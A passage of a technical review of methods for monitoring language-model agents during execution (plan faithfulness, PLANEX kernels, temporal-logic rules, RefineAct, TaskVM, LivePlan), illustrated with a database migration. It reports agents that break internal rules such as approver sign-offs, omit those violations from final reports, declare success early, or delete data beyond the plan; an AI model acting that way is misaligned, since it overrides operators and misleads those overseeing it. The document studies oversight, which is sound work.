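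Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, used a loop like this on Mobipick, an indoor robot with an arm, and in simulation on Valdemar, an agricultural robot. OpenAI's o3 model writes a brief plan, requests a snapshot of the robot's surroundings, performs one action and checks for unexpected events. Replanning "emerges from the interaction loop" as the model reads new results, and the program contains no routine for it. In one test, the simulated battery ran low during a tour of three locations. The model interrupted the tour, sent the robot back to its shelter to charge, then resumed the tour where it had left off.

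This only works if the model is told why an action failed, so every robot skill returns a short report, such as "success" or an error that the arm can't reach a position. Lima and colleagues consider these reports critical because without them the model may make up a plausible but false cause. In the migration, a message that the new database rejected 60 records for invalid postcodes would keep the agent from attributing the failure to the network.

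Written instructions constrained the robots less reliably than the fixed list of permitted calls, which held because the software could not execute anything else. The prompt specified when to check for events, but the model checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and changing the prompt didn't fix this. In one long task, the robot put a box on a table without first updating its view of the table, which caused no harm because there was enough space. The model also checks for events only between actions, so if the battery runs low while a robot is driving away from its charger, the robot will continue to its destination. These findings come from proof-of-concept trials without success rates.

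### How often agents keep the structure they declare

Oota and colleagues measured how much difference enforcement makes. They ran the same tasks under three conditions:

- **Flat ReAct:** the model acts one step at a time without an explicit plan.
- **Plan+ReAct:** the model writes a plan first, and the plan then stands in the prompt of the same ReAct loop.
- **Planning-as-Routing:** the model chooses one of four planning modes, and a fixed rule passes the task to a controller built for that mode.

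The "predefined" mode follows a list of steps that nobody may change. The "sequential" mode is a planner–executor–replanner loop. In "hierarchical" mode, a coordinator splits the goal into subgoals and delegates them. In "search" mode, the system writes several competing plans, runs each from a fresh start and has a judge select the best run.

The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (134 household tasks in a simulated home), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), WebArena (204 web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs). The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and most settings had three runs.

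A rule-based verifier then compared each Plan+ReAct run with its declared plan. It removed text that didn't describe an action and matched each remaining step to the agent's actions using rules for that benchmark. A run kept its structure only if every step that the verifier could score appeared in the declared order, though other actions could come in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

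| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Oota and colleagues' abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three benchmarks, excluding WebArena, but their results include 12.1% for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench Verified. The correct range is 12–45% for those three benchmarks and 12–68% for all four. The WebArena figures need particular care because the paper reports them inconsistently. The main text gives 66–69% and an average plan length below four steps, whereas the full results show 42–68% and averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps.

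Pass rates decline with plan length partly because a plan passes only if every step is carried out in its place. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of doing this for each step, it would pass 51% of three-step plans, 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. Most of the Mind2Web results roughly follow this pattern. The decline is steeper on ALFWorld, so longer plans seem to cause additional problems there. Many of the long plans are hierarchical, and no model kept the plan's structure in more than about 11% of its hierarchical ALFWorld runs.

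Some of the failures may also be legitimate changes of plan. Sequential mode lets the agent revise its remaining steps, but the verifier compares the run with the originally declared steps. DeepSeek-V4 chose this mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks.

People don't agree well on what counts as keeping to a plan, either. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%, with a kappa of only 0.35. The verifier's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. In one published example, the plan is to put a pillow on the sofa and then look for a second one, but the agent finds both pillows on the same armchair. It no longer needs to search for the second pillow, so a reader could reasonably judge that skipping the search either keeps to the plan or departs from it.

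The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and they don't show how many departures were mistakes. But by this measure, most runs on three of the four benchmarks departed from the declared structure, so a supervisor can't assume the agent will follow a plan in the prompt.

### What enforcement gained

The headline gains are for DeepSeek-V4 with the best single controller for each benchmark. Its success rate rose from 48% with Plan+ReAct to 92% with search on ALFWorld, and from 36% with Plan+ReAct to 44% with the hierarchical controller on SWE-bench Verified. Oota and colleagues used these results to identify the best controllers. When the model chose a controller for each task, which is called routing, the rates were 72% and about 42%. Gemma-4 started lower and gained more with its best controller on each benchmark, rising from 15% to 60% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 29% on SWE-bench. Across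 the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, routing beat Plan+ReAct in ten but did worse than the best single controller in eleven.

These results don't show that faithfulness to the plan caused the success. The routed runs follow their declared order by construction, and Oota and colleagues didn't run the verifier on them. A run can also follow the order without finishing the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 units, of which the agent completed 2.0. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks, even though this controller repaired the most bugs.

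Extra computation could also explain the gains. The search controller ran about three attempts per task, so Oota and colleagues also ran Flat ReAct three times and had the same judge choose. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4's score from 44% to 53%, far below the 92% it reached with search, so extra attempts explain little of that gain. On SWE-bench, three ReAct attempts reached 41%, compared with 38% for one attempt and 44% for the hierarchical controller. The hierarchical controller makes more model calls than plain ReAct, and the study has no control that matches its computation, so much of this smaller gain could come from those extra calls.

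Search also depends on being able to start again. A company can't switch its application over three times and keep the best outcome, although it could let the agent practise on a copy of the database.

The choice of mode remained unsolved. Oota and colleagues kept the proportions in which each model chose the four modes but shuffled the choices among the tasks. The models' real choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld when choosing its own modes fell from 72% to 66% with extended reasoning, though examples of tasks with suitable modes raised it from 66% to 81%. Even a perfect choice may add little. With the right mode for every ALFWorld task, DeepSeek-V4 would have solved 95%, while at least one of three runs with search succeeded on 98%. A developer could reasonably test a few controllers on typical tasks and use the best one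 for all of them.

For supervisors who approve plans, a good-looking plan is weak evidence that the run will go well. When a language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing their execution, the scores had correlations of at most 0.18 with success. DeepSeek-V4's plans under Plan+ReAct averaged 2.84 and led to success in 48% of tasks, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded in 91%.

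### A symbolic planner in charge of language-model agents

A different proposal takes the ordering of steps away from the language model entirely. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a workshop paper for the 2026 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues argue that language models are still poor at long plans but useful for individual steps. They propose that a symbolic planner decide which agent to call and when. The planner is a program that searches a formal model of the available actions for a sequence that reaches the goal, and each action is a call to a language-model agent.

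The agents supply the flexibility that the formal model lacks. In the demonstration, the planner arranges a trip in steps such as "book a flight" and "book a hotel", and an agent chooses among real options. The same agent can book flights, hotels and taxis, because only the text of the request changes. It can also fill in details that the model leaves out, such as a departure time.

After each booking, a monitor checks the result, and the response depends on the type of failure:

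- If the agent booked nothing, for example because it only imagined a booking, it tries again.
- If it booked something other than the planned item, the system keeps the booking, updates the formal description of the current state and plans the remaining steps again.
- If the booking clashes with the schedule, the system removes it and makes a new plan around the others.

This gives an observer a readable plan and a definite reason for each new plan. But someone has to write the formal model and keep it up to date. In the demonstration, the model omitted the booking agent's budget, so the agent sometimes contradicted the plan by replacing the planned item with a cheaper one. Daneshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be detailed enough to divide the work sensibly and small enough for the planner to solve. They suggest that agents could propose additions to it. They present the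 system as a demonstration of feasibility and report no success rate.

A planner also plans as if its model were exactly correct. If copying always produces a complete copy in the migration model, the planner will leave out the check in S3, because it isn't needed to reach the goal. To include the check, someone has to make "a query has confirmed the copy" a precondition of S4.

Lima and colleagues offer their robot as an alternative to such expert-written models. They described the robot and its tasks in ordinary language and adapted the system from one robot to the other in about a day. But they found that describing a domain robustly takes a lot of work. They often had to repeat safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the language model still broke them occasionally. A first version takes less work in ordinary language, but a planner using a formal model must satisfy its preconditions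 every time. That reliability may justify the modelling work for a company that runs similar migrations every week.

### Decisions inside a step

All these controllers make the order of steps visible, but they leave decisions within a step to whatever carries it out. Daneshi and colleagues acknowledge that their planner doesn't fully control how an agent performs its part. Lima and colleagues' robot charged its battery to 80%, 90% or 100% on different runs because nobody had specified a target. At the Advanced Light Source, a plan can include a step that writes and runs a program. The program doesn't exist when the operator approves the plan, so Osprey lets operators inspect the code separately before it runs.

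Suppose the new database in the migration rejects 60 records because their postcodes are invalid. The agent could follow the plan and write those records to a file, or it could blank out the postcodes and copy the records again. In the second case, the new table would have 10,000 rows, the search for missing customer numbers would find none, and any of these controllers would move on to S4 in the planned order.

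## Checking the state of the world against the plan

An agent can follow its plan and still damage the data, for example by blanking out 60 postcodes to get the records into a new database. Checking the order of the steps would not reveal the error, so a monitor has to compare the data with an expectation that someone wrote down beforehand. Such a comparison can show whether the agent can take the next action, whether the rest of the plan will still reach the goal, and whether a better plan or goal has appeared. If a colleague has meanwhile copied most of the records by hand, copying the rest may be quicker than starting again. If the company has decided to drop the new application, the migration should stop even though every step would work.

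A monitor can check the next action using only that action's preconditions, but to check the remaining steps it also needs the goal and the effects of each of those steps.

### Working backwards from the goal

De Giacomo and colleagues' monitor for the tower of blocks simulated the rest of the program whenever something changed. It usually takes less computation to work out before the run what must be true ahead of each step, and then check only those conditions during the run. Planning researchers call the advance calculation regression. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) defines the regression of a condition through an action as a formula that holds before the action if and only if the condition holds after it.

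For simple actions the calculation is short. STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s, described each action by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. With actions of this kind, the conditions before step i are:

Cᵢ = (Cᵢ₊₁ − Addᵢ) ∪ Preᵢ, provided that step i deletes nothing in Cᵢ₊₁

Cᵢ₊₁ is the set of conditions that must hold after the step, which for the last step is the goal. The formula removes the conditions that the step brings about and adds the step's preconditions. If the step deletes a fact that the rest of the plan needs, the sequence can't work from any starting state.

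A simplified description of the migration looks like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: back up | old table | backup | nothing |
| S2: copy | old table | complete | nothing |
| S3: compare | old table, complete | confirmed | nothing |
| S4: switch | confirmed | switched | nothing |
| S5: delete | old table, backup, switched | deleted | old table |

"Complete" means that the new table contains every customer number in the old one. It is one of the preconditions of S3, which confirms the copy. In this version, S2 starts by emptying the new table, so a second attempt doesn't create duplicates.

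The goal is "complete", "switched" and "deleted". Going back through S5 removes "deleted", which S5 adds, and brings in S5's three preconditions. Going back through S4 removes "switched" and brings in "confirmed". The full result is:

- before S5: old table, backup, complete, switched
- before S4: old table, backup, complete, confirmed
- before S3: old table, backup, complete
- before S2: old table, backup
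- before S1: old table

S5's own preconditions in this table don't include "complete", so a monitor that checked only the next action would allow the deletion with 60 customers missing. Regression carries "complete" back from the goal to every step after the copy, so a monitor that checks the remaining plan will stop the deletion.

The proviso about deleted facts lets software catch ordering errors before the run starts. If a planner put S5 before S2, S5 would delete the old table that the copy in S2 needs. The calculation fails at that point, so software can reject the plan without running it.

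### The triangle table and PLANEX

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX, the program that carried out STRIPS's plans on a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. PLANEX keeps the conditions for all steps in one table. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, call it a triangle table. For the migration it would look like this:

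| Needed by | True at the start | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 | From S4 | From S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | old table | | | | | |
| S2 | old table | | | | | |
| S3 | old table | | complete | | | |
| S4 | | | | confirmed | | |
| S5 | old table | backup | | | switched | |
| Goal | | | complete | | switched | deleted |

Each column shows where a fact comes from, and each row shows which step relies on it. To find the conditions for resuming at S4, a reader takes the S4 row and the rows below it, keeping only the columns to the left of "From S4". That rectangle contains "confirmed", "old table", "backup" and "complete", the same four conditions that regression gives. Fikes and his colleagues call such a rectangle a kernel.

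Before every action, PLANEX searches the kernels backwards from the goal. If the goal row is true, it stops because the task is finished. Otherwise it carries out the latest step whose whole kernel is true. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

Suppose S2 has just copied 9,940 records and a query for missing customer numbers has found 60. "Old table" and "backup" are true and "complete" is false. The goal row and the kernels for S5, S4 and S3 all contain "complete", so they are false. The kernel for S2 contains only "old table" and "backup", so it is true and PLANEX runs the copy again. If a colleague had already loaded all 10,000 records before S2 began, the kernel for S3 would have been true, and PLANEX would have skipped the copy.

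If somebody had deleted the old table after S1, no kernel would be true. Fikes has STRIPS then treat each kernel as a possible goal, so a few extra steps can lead back to the original plan. Here, restoring the old table from the backup would take one step and make the kernel for S2 true.

The search also reduces the number of tests. One false fact rules out every kernel that contains it, so PLANEX did not test those kernels further. This saved time because PLANEX had to make a slow call to a theorem prover to decide whether a fact followed from the robot's model of the world. A monitor for the migration would avoid database queries in the same way.

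Fikes illustrates the method by describing how he expected one run to go. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of the world has three errors. The model misplaces box 1 (which is already beside box 2), omits a fifth box, and shows a closed door as open. The robot heads for box 1 and bumps into the unknown box. It backs off, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to its model. The conditions for the first step still hold, so PLANEX runs that step again by a different route. The robot finds nothing where the model places box 1, and takes another picture to correct the model. PLANEX can now skip the push to bring boxes 1 and 2 together. When the robot reaches the closed door, no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans five steps through a third room. The robot then returns to the last step of the original plan.

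The 1972 version also replaces specific names in a plan with variables. If another box already stands under the window the robot has to reach, PLANEX can use that box instead of fetching the one in the plan.

PLANEX chooses each step from the present state and does not count earlier attempts. If the new database rejects the 60 records as malformed, the kernel for S2 will be true after every failed copy, and PLANEX will retry the copy forever. The plan's retry limit has to end this loop, and what to do then is a separate decision.

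### Storing the reasons why a plan was best

A plan can still work after a change has made another plan better. An agent could make a new plan after every change, but that can take too long. Fritz and McIlraith worked with robot football teams, which typically observe the field ten times a second and must decide each time whether to keep their plan.

Fritz and McIlraith's solution is to save part of the planner's search. While the planner looks for the lowest-cost plan, it also considers alternatives, many of which it develops only partway. For each remaining step, they store the conditions under which the current plan works, a formula for its cost, and the same information for each alternative. Regression expresses all of this in terms of the state before the step. When a discrepancy appears, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact. It triggers replanning if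 the current plan no longer works or if an alternative is now possible and appears to have a lower cost.

In the paper's example, an agent can buy goods at either of two markets. Each plan costs the drive plus the quantity times the price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving costs 10 for market 1 and 30 for market 2, and that each item costs 5 at market 1 and 3 at market 2. For five items, market 1 is cheaper, at 35 against 45. If the order grows to twelve, market 2 becomes cheaper, at 66 against 70, and the monitor calls for a new plan. If the price changes at a third market that neither plan uses, the agent carries on because no stored formula includes that price.

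The main experiment used nine purchasing problems from a planning competition. Fritz and McIlraith solved each problem, changed one fact at a time and compared their monitor with planning from scratch in 2,574 cases. The monitor was faster by a factor of 209 on average and slower in only eight cases. It established that the existing plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and that the plan no longer worked in 105. In the other 684, it triggered replanning because an alternative appeared better, but the planner returned the old plan in 340 of them. On two problems from another domain, the monitor was faster by a factor of about 140 on average.

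The monitor therefore triggered replanning 789 times, and 43% of these were unnecessary. The stored alternatives are often only the beginnings of plans, with optimistic estimates for the rest, so some look better than they turn out to be. This error leads only to unnecessary replanning. The monitor never continues with a plan that has stopped being the best, as long as its descriptions of the actions and the current state are accurate. The speed-up might be smaller in practice, where several facts can change at once.

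A language model that writes a plan doesn't record the alternatives it rejected or how they compared with the plan it chose. An operator could ask the agent for a rougher record, such as a note that it chose a bulk copy because the network was fast. A monitor could then check the network speed and ignore changes that don't affect the choice.

### Preconditions that a language model writes

PLANEX relied on people to describe every robot action by hand. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses language models to produce the descriptions from the user's instruction. One model call translates the instruction into a goal with safety conditions, in the logic programming language Prolog. A second model call divides the goal into tool calls and gives each one a precondition and a postcondition, which states the tool call's expected effect. The second model call also marks steps that need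 the user's confirmation and lists dangerous text patterns, such as a command that erases an entire disk.

During the run, ordinary software intercepts every action the agent proposes. It looks for dangerous patterns and checks whether earlier steps have established the action's precondition. It can then approve the action, approve it if the user confirms it, send it back with an explanation, or reject it. If the agent tries to declare the task finished before the last step's postcondition has been recorded, the software sends the agent back.

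Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools so that mistakes do no real harm. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. Failures fell from 88% to 40% in software development, where many dangerous actions are recognizable commands, but only from 84% to 48% for smart-home devices and robots. The checks added about 20 seconds to a task that took 34 seconds without them.

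The software sent back 292 of 1,081 proposed actions, and the agent found an acceptable replacement for 68% of those within three attempts. When it didn't, the software let the last proposed action go ahead even though that action didn't meet RefineAct's preconditions, unless the agent was trying to declare the task finished.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the checks. Batole and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model in one part of the paper and o1, a stronger model, in another. In either case, o1 wrote the plan used for the corrections, which tell the agent what step to take next. The study did not test an agent that received the same plan without the checks, so the plan itself may account for part of the gain.

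The bigger problem for the migration is that RefineAct checks whether steps come in a sensible order but not whether they worked. It records an action's postcondition when it approves the action, without observing the result. It would record "complete" when it approves the copy command and "confirmed" when it approves the comparison, so it would pass the run in which the agent counts 9,940 rows and carries on.

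### Reading the result instead of the agent's report

The agent's own account can't fill this gap. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks in which finishing the job required breaking a rule in an internal document, for example by overriding an approver's sign-off. Almost all violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, and in most of the judged runs the agent had written the rule down before acting. The agents' final reports often didn't disclose the violation.

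In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) assign checking to a separate verifier. Their system, TaskVM, supervises agents that operate applications through the screen. It represents a task as three sets of facts: the desired state, the facts that must not change, and the state that the applications currently display. If the user postpones a project briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. The task counts as done only when new screenshots show that the desired changes have happened and the protected facts have not changed.

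The protected facts would catch the blanked postcodes, because a rule that every copied field must keep its old value would fail for those 60 records. However, the check would have to use information shown on a screen, because TaskVM's verifier has access only to what a human user could see.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two agents that had no such verifier, on 36 tasks. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly on screenshots and 17 for one that wrote a plan first. The direct agent often declared success before a web page had saved the change. TaskVM took about nine minutes per task and the direct agent about four. A lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence for a higher success rate. The case for independent observation doesn't depend on that lead, because a slow check before S5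 does far less harm than losing 60 customers.

### Rules that span several steps

A precondition applies only when the agent reaches the step it belongs to. Suppose the new database runs out of disk space during S2 and the agent deletes the old table to make room. The preconditions of S5 don't help, because the agent isn't carrying out S5. A rule such as "never delete the old table before the counts match" covers the whole run, including actions that the plan doesn't mention.

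Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule for the migration becomes:

¬delete U match

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula means "no deletion until the counts match". After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. This rewriting is called progression, and it is the forward counterpart of regression. If the agent has neither deleted the table nor found matching counts, the formula stays the same. Once the counts match, the rule is permanently satisfied. If a deletion comes first, nothing the agent does later can satisfy the rule, and the monitor reports a violation along with the steps that led to it.

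This formula is satisfied the first time the counts match, so it permits a deletion a week later even if somebody has emptied the new table in the meantime. "Always, if the agent deletes the old table, the counts match at that moment" is stricter. Some rules never produce an alarm, such as Alamdari and colleagues' example that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. Payment could still come tomorrow, so no finite log can show a violation, and an operator who wants an alarm has to add a deadline.

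Alamdari and colleagues divide the work between a labeller, which identifies what happened at each step, and a program that applies the formula. The labeller can be a language model, a database query or a test. The usual alternative is to give a language model the entire log and ask it to find violations. They compared the two methods on logs from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and measured temperatures in simulated environments. Small models that only labelled events matched or outperformed leading models that judged the whole log. The models judging whole logs became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and event types grew.

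The correct answers in this comparison came from the same formula-based program with perfect labels. If a judge read an ambiguous English rule differently from the person who translated it into logic, that reading would count as an error. The decline with distance is still a good reason not to rely on a model's reading of a log with thousands of lines.

*VIGIL* (2026) applies whole-run rules to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that developers publish for agents to use. It reports finding 95.8% of violations, with 89.6% of its alarms correct, in a test on 152 labelled runs and 216 runs of real skills, including some from NVIDIA and Anthropic. The test exposed 34 confirmed violations.

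### Predicting a violation

Because an alarm after the deletion comes too late, Alamdari and colleagues also estimate the risk of a violation before it happens. Their monitor samples several possible continuations from the agent's model without carrying them out, and calculates the share that would break the rule. If 8 of 20 sampled next actions delete the old table before a comparison, the estimated risk is 40%. If the risk exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor intervenes by requesting another action, reminding the model of the rule, or handing the decision to a safer model. According to the paper, this significantly reduced violations while mostly preserving the agents' performance.

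The estimate is most reliable one action ahead. To forecast further ahead, the monitor has the model continue without new observations, so the model must predict the results of its own tool calls. If it predicts that the comparison will find 10,000 rows, the forecast will miss the danger that arises when the real comparison finds 9,940.

*PrefixGuard* uses past runs instead of sampled ones. One of its rules for customer-service tasks requires the agent to read a record after changing it. The monitor tracks this rule, and it estimated the probability that the task would fail within three steps at 10% when the rule was satisfied, 16% when a read was outstanding and 31% when the agent had broken the rule. Without tracking the rule, it would have estimated 14% in all three situations. The migration is in the second situation between S2 and S3, when the agent has written to the new table but not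 yet read it back. A task can also fail without a broken rule, and the 16% and 31% estimates each come from fewer than 70 observations.

### Where the checks fail

All of these methods depend on a correct description of what each action does. The description of S2 above says that it deletes nothing, which is true enough before the switch, when the new table contains nothing of value. Suppose someone notices the 60 missing customers a day after S4. "Old table" and "backup" are true and "complete" is false, so PLANEX goes back to S2, which starts by emptying the new table. This erases every customer who signed up during that day, and the copy from the old database doesn't restore them. "Complete" is then true, because it refers only to customers in the old table, so the plan continues to the deletion. A precondition on S2 that the application still uses the old database would have prevented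 the second copy, but whoever wrote the description would have had to think of it.

A correct description doesn't help if the monitor has the wrong facts. Fritz and McIlraith assume that the monitor receives the actual state, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that their verdicts are sound only for a labeller that makes no mistakes. Some facts are easier to establish than others. A query can compare two lists of customer numbers exactly, but deciding whether an agent greeted a customer warmly takes judgement. If the monitor gets "complete" from the copying tool's success message, even a perfect triangle table will send the agent on to S3 and S4 after an incomplete copy. PLANEX has the useful default of treating a fact as false until it can prove it. If the query for missing customers times out, a monitor with the same default will at worst repeat a copy that had worked.

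Preconditions that a language model writes can have the same gaps as the agent's own understanding of the task. Batole and colleagues illustrate their method with an instruction to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The first translation keeps the threshold, but in the published plan the transfer requires only that the balance is known. With $600 in the account, that precondition holds, and the transfer needs only the user's confirmation to go ahead. In TaskVM, the agent and the verifier have separate prompts and histories but run on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two could make the same mistakes.

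An operator can test the conditions before relying on them. For the migration, the operator can make one practice copy of the new table with 60 customers removed and another with 60 postcodes blanked out. The conditions for S4 should be false for both copies. The search for missing customer numbers detects the removed customers but not the blank postcodes, so S4 also needs a comparison of the fields.

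## Detecting drift in the agent's behaviour

Suppose that during S2 the agent opens the same configuration file forty times. The old table still exists, the backup works and nobody has deleted anything, so every condition in the plan holds, but the migration isn't progressing. A monitor can detect this only from the trajectory. Drift is behaviour that departs from the declared plan or stops making progress, and it often leaves a pattern in the sequence of actions, such as a loop or a missing phase. These patterns are similar across jobs, so a developer can write a rule once instead of writing conditions for every step of every plan. But a monitor that uses only these rules doesn't check the state of the world, so it would pass the run BCVAD, in which the agent counts 9,940 rows and continues.

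### Ten signs of drift

LivePlan, which Liu and colleagues presented in August 2026, watches SWE-agent while it repairs software. It finds repetition in the Graphectory graph of the agent's actions and thoughts, and skipped or overlong phases in the Langutory string. It looks for ten signals:

| Signal | What the monitor finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Premature patching | The agent edits code before it has located the bug | Block |
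| Skipped patching | The agent finishes without producing a patch | Block |
| Skipped validation | The agent submits a patch without testing it | Block |
| Thought oscillation | The same reasoning keeps coming back without progress | Block |
| Action oscillation | The same action or cycle of actions keeps coming back | Block |
| Prolonged navigation | Many steps in a row go into searching the code | Advise |
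| Prolonged reproduction | Many steps in a row go into reproducing the bug | Advise |
| Prolonged patching | Many steps in a row are edits | Advise |
| Prolonged validation | Many steps in a row are tests | Advise |
| Repeated action | The agent does something again, such as viewing the same lines | Advise |

LivePlan blocks the first five because they can easily lead to a wrong patch or no patch at all. The other five may be inefficient, but they may also be what a hard bug requires, so LivePlan lets the agent continue and adds some advice. Each step goes as follows:

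1. The agent's model proposes an action. Before the action runs, LivePlan adds it provisionally to the graph and the string.
2. Fixed rules check both for the ten signals. If they find none, the action runs.
3. If they find one, LivePlan selects a prepared message for that signal. If at least five steps have passed since it last consulted the adviser, which is a separate language model, it asks the adviser for a more specific suggestion and uses that instead.
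4. If the signal is a blocking one, LivePlan throws the action away and gives the agent the advice. Otherwise the action runs and the advice follows it.

The adviser receives the bug report, the steps since the last alarm, its own previous advice and the prepared message. It recommends only the next step, because a longer plan would restrict the agent more and take up more of its context.

A phase counts as too long after seven consecutive steps. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold from runs without LivePlan, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent fixed the bug and 7.61 when it didn't. These averages are close together, so many successful runs must also exceed seven steps.

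LivePlan blocks at most five times in a row and then lets the next action through, so that repeated blocks can't stall a run forever. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repair tasks, 56% of runs without LivePlan contained a blocking signal, and 34% of the finished runs with LivePlan still did. Letting the action through is reasonable for a patch that a developer will review later. In the migration, however, an agent that kept trying to skip the count could switch the application over on its sixth attempt, so the controller still needs its own lock on S4 and S5.

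### Keeping the judge apart from the adviser

A simpler design would show the trajectory to a language model every few steps and ask what the agent should do differently. Liu and colleagues object that asking a model for corrections encourages it to find something to correct. In one of their examples, an adviser model reviewed a DeepSeek-V3 run every five steps. At step 10, the agent had just opened the code that contained the bug, but the adviser concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. By the time the adviser suggested a patch, after step 15, the agent had decided to stop.

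SAGE, an earlier method, revises the plan only after the run is over. A stronger model reads the whole trajectory and writes a new plan, and the agent starts again from the beginning. An agent told to follow a plan may have trouble noticing that the plan is wrong. For one bug that the agent had already fixed on its own, the new plan included a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch.

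LivePlan's rules always give the same result for the same trajectory, so they can't report a nonexistent problem in this way. They can still flag a run that is going well, and the adviser then has to suggest something.

### What the corrections gained

Liu and colleagues tested three agents on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The adviser was GPT-5.2-Codex for the agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 for the agent running on MiniMax-M2.5. They compared LivePlan with SAGE and with two reduced versions of LivePlan. One used only the prepared messages, and the other had no rules and consulted the adviser every five steps. The table shows the share of bugs fixed and the average cost per task.

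| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.76%, $0.05 | 13.17%, $0.78 | 52.5%, $0.24 |
| SAGE | 18.79%, $0.23 | 18.18%, $1.16 | 50.38%, $0.34 |
| Prepared messages only | 25.00%, $0.11 | 18.94%, $0.98 | 54.17%, $0.23 |
| Periodic adviser | 28.79%, $0.12 | 26.14%, $0.84 | 54.54%, $0.32 |
| LivePlan | 34.09%, $0.15 | 28.41%, $1.04 | 57.95%, $0.24 |

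On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the success rate from 38.2% to 49.4% for DeepSeek-V3, from 37.8% to 48.4% for Gemini and from 74.2% to 79.2% for MiniMax. Across both benchmarks, it increased the cost per task by about $0.08 on average. The rules take a few milliseconds to run, and the adviser costs between one and six cents per task. Most of DeepSeek-V3's extra cost on SWE-bench Pro came from longer runs, which grew from 16 steps to 30, partly because LivePlan stopped the agent from skipping its tests. Gemini's runs became shorter.

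LivePlan beat the unaided agent in all six comparisons. Its lead over the periodic adviser is much less certain, because it is only 14, 6 and 9 tasks out of about 264. Liu and colleagues also ran the unaided agents a second time and repeated the comparison on the 80% to 88% of tasks where both runs had the same outcome. On those tasks, LivePlan's gains over the unaided agent shrank to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, about three fifths of their original size, and with Gemini it solved only one more task than the periodic adviser. This filter removes borderline tasks, where good advice is most likely to make a difference, so the smaller figures may be too pessimistic.

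It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from monitoring. The adviser was always a stronger model than the agent, which Liu and colleagues consider a prerequisite because a model of equal ability would have little to add. But a stronger model may simply be able to fix the bug itself. In one run, the adviser named all five elements of the correct repair. The version with prepared messages better shows what the rules achieve without such help. On the tasks with stable outcomes, it gained 0.5, 3.8 and 0.0 points. A company that already uses the strongest model it can afford would probably see gains closer to these.

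Two of the three agents ran on older models, DeepSeek-V3 from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and drifted in ways that the agent on the newest model, MiniMax-M2.5, mostly didn't. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected oscillation in 96% of DeepSeek-V3's runs and a skipped phase in 81%, compared with 10% and 2% for MiniMax-M2.5. The most common signals for MiniMax-M2.5 were long navigation and repeated actions. Rules against loops and skipped tests will probably matter less as models improve.

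Liu and colleagues emphasize that LivePlan rarely makes an agent fail a task it would otherwise solve. With LivePlan, the three agents failed 2, 2 and 7 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks they had solved alone, compared with 16, 11 and 17 with the periodic adviser and 26, 12 and 22 with SAGE. But an agent may also solve a task on one unaided attempt and fail it on another. If the first of the two unaided runs is the one in the main comparison, the published percentages imply that the second run lost roughly 13 to 16 of the first run's successes per model. The periodic adviser's losses are therefore about what chance would produce, and only some of SAGE's clearly exceed that level. LivePlan lost fewer tasks than the second unaided run, so its advice may also have rescued some runs that would otherwise have failed.

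### Corrections that users cannot see

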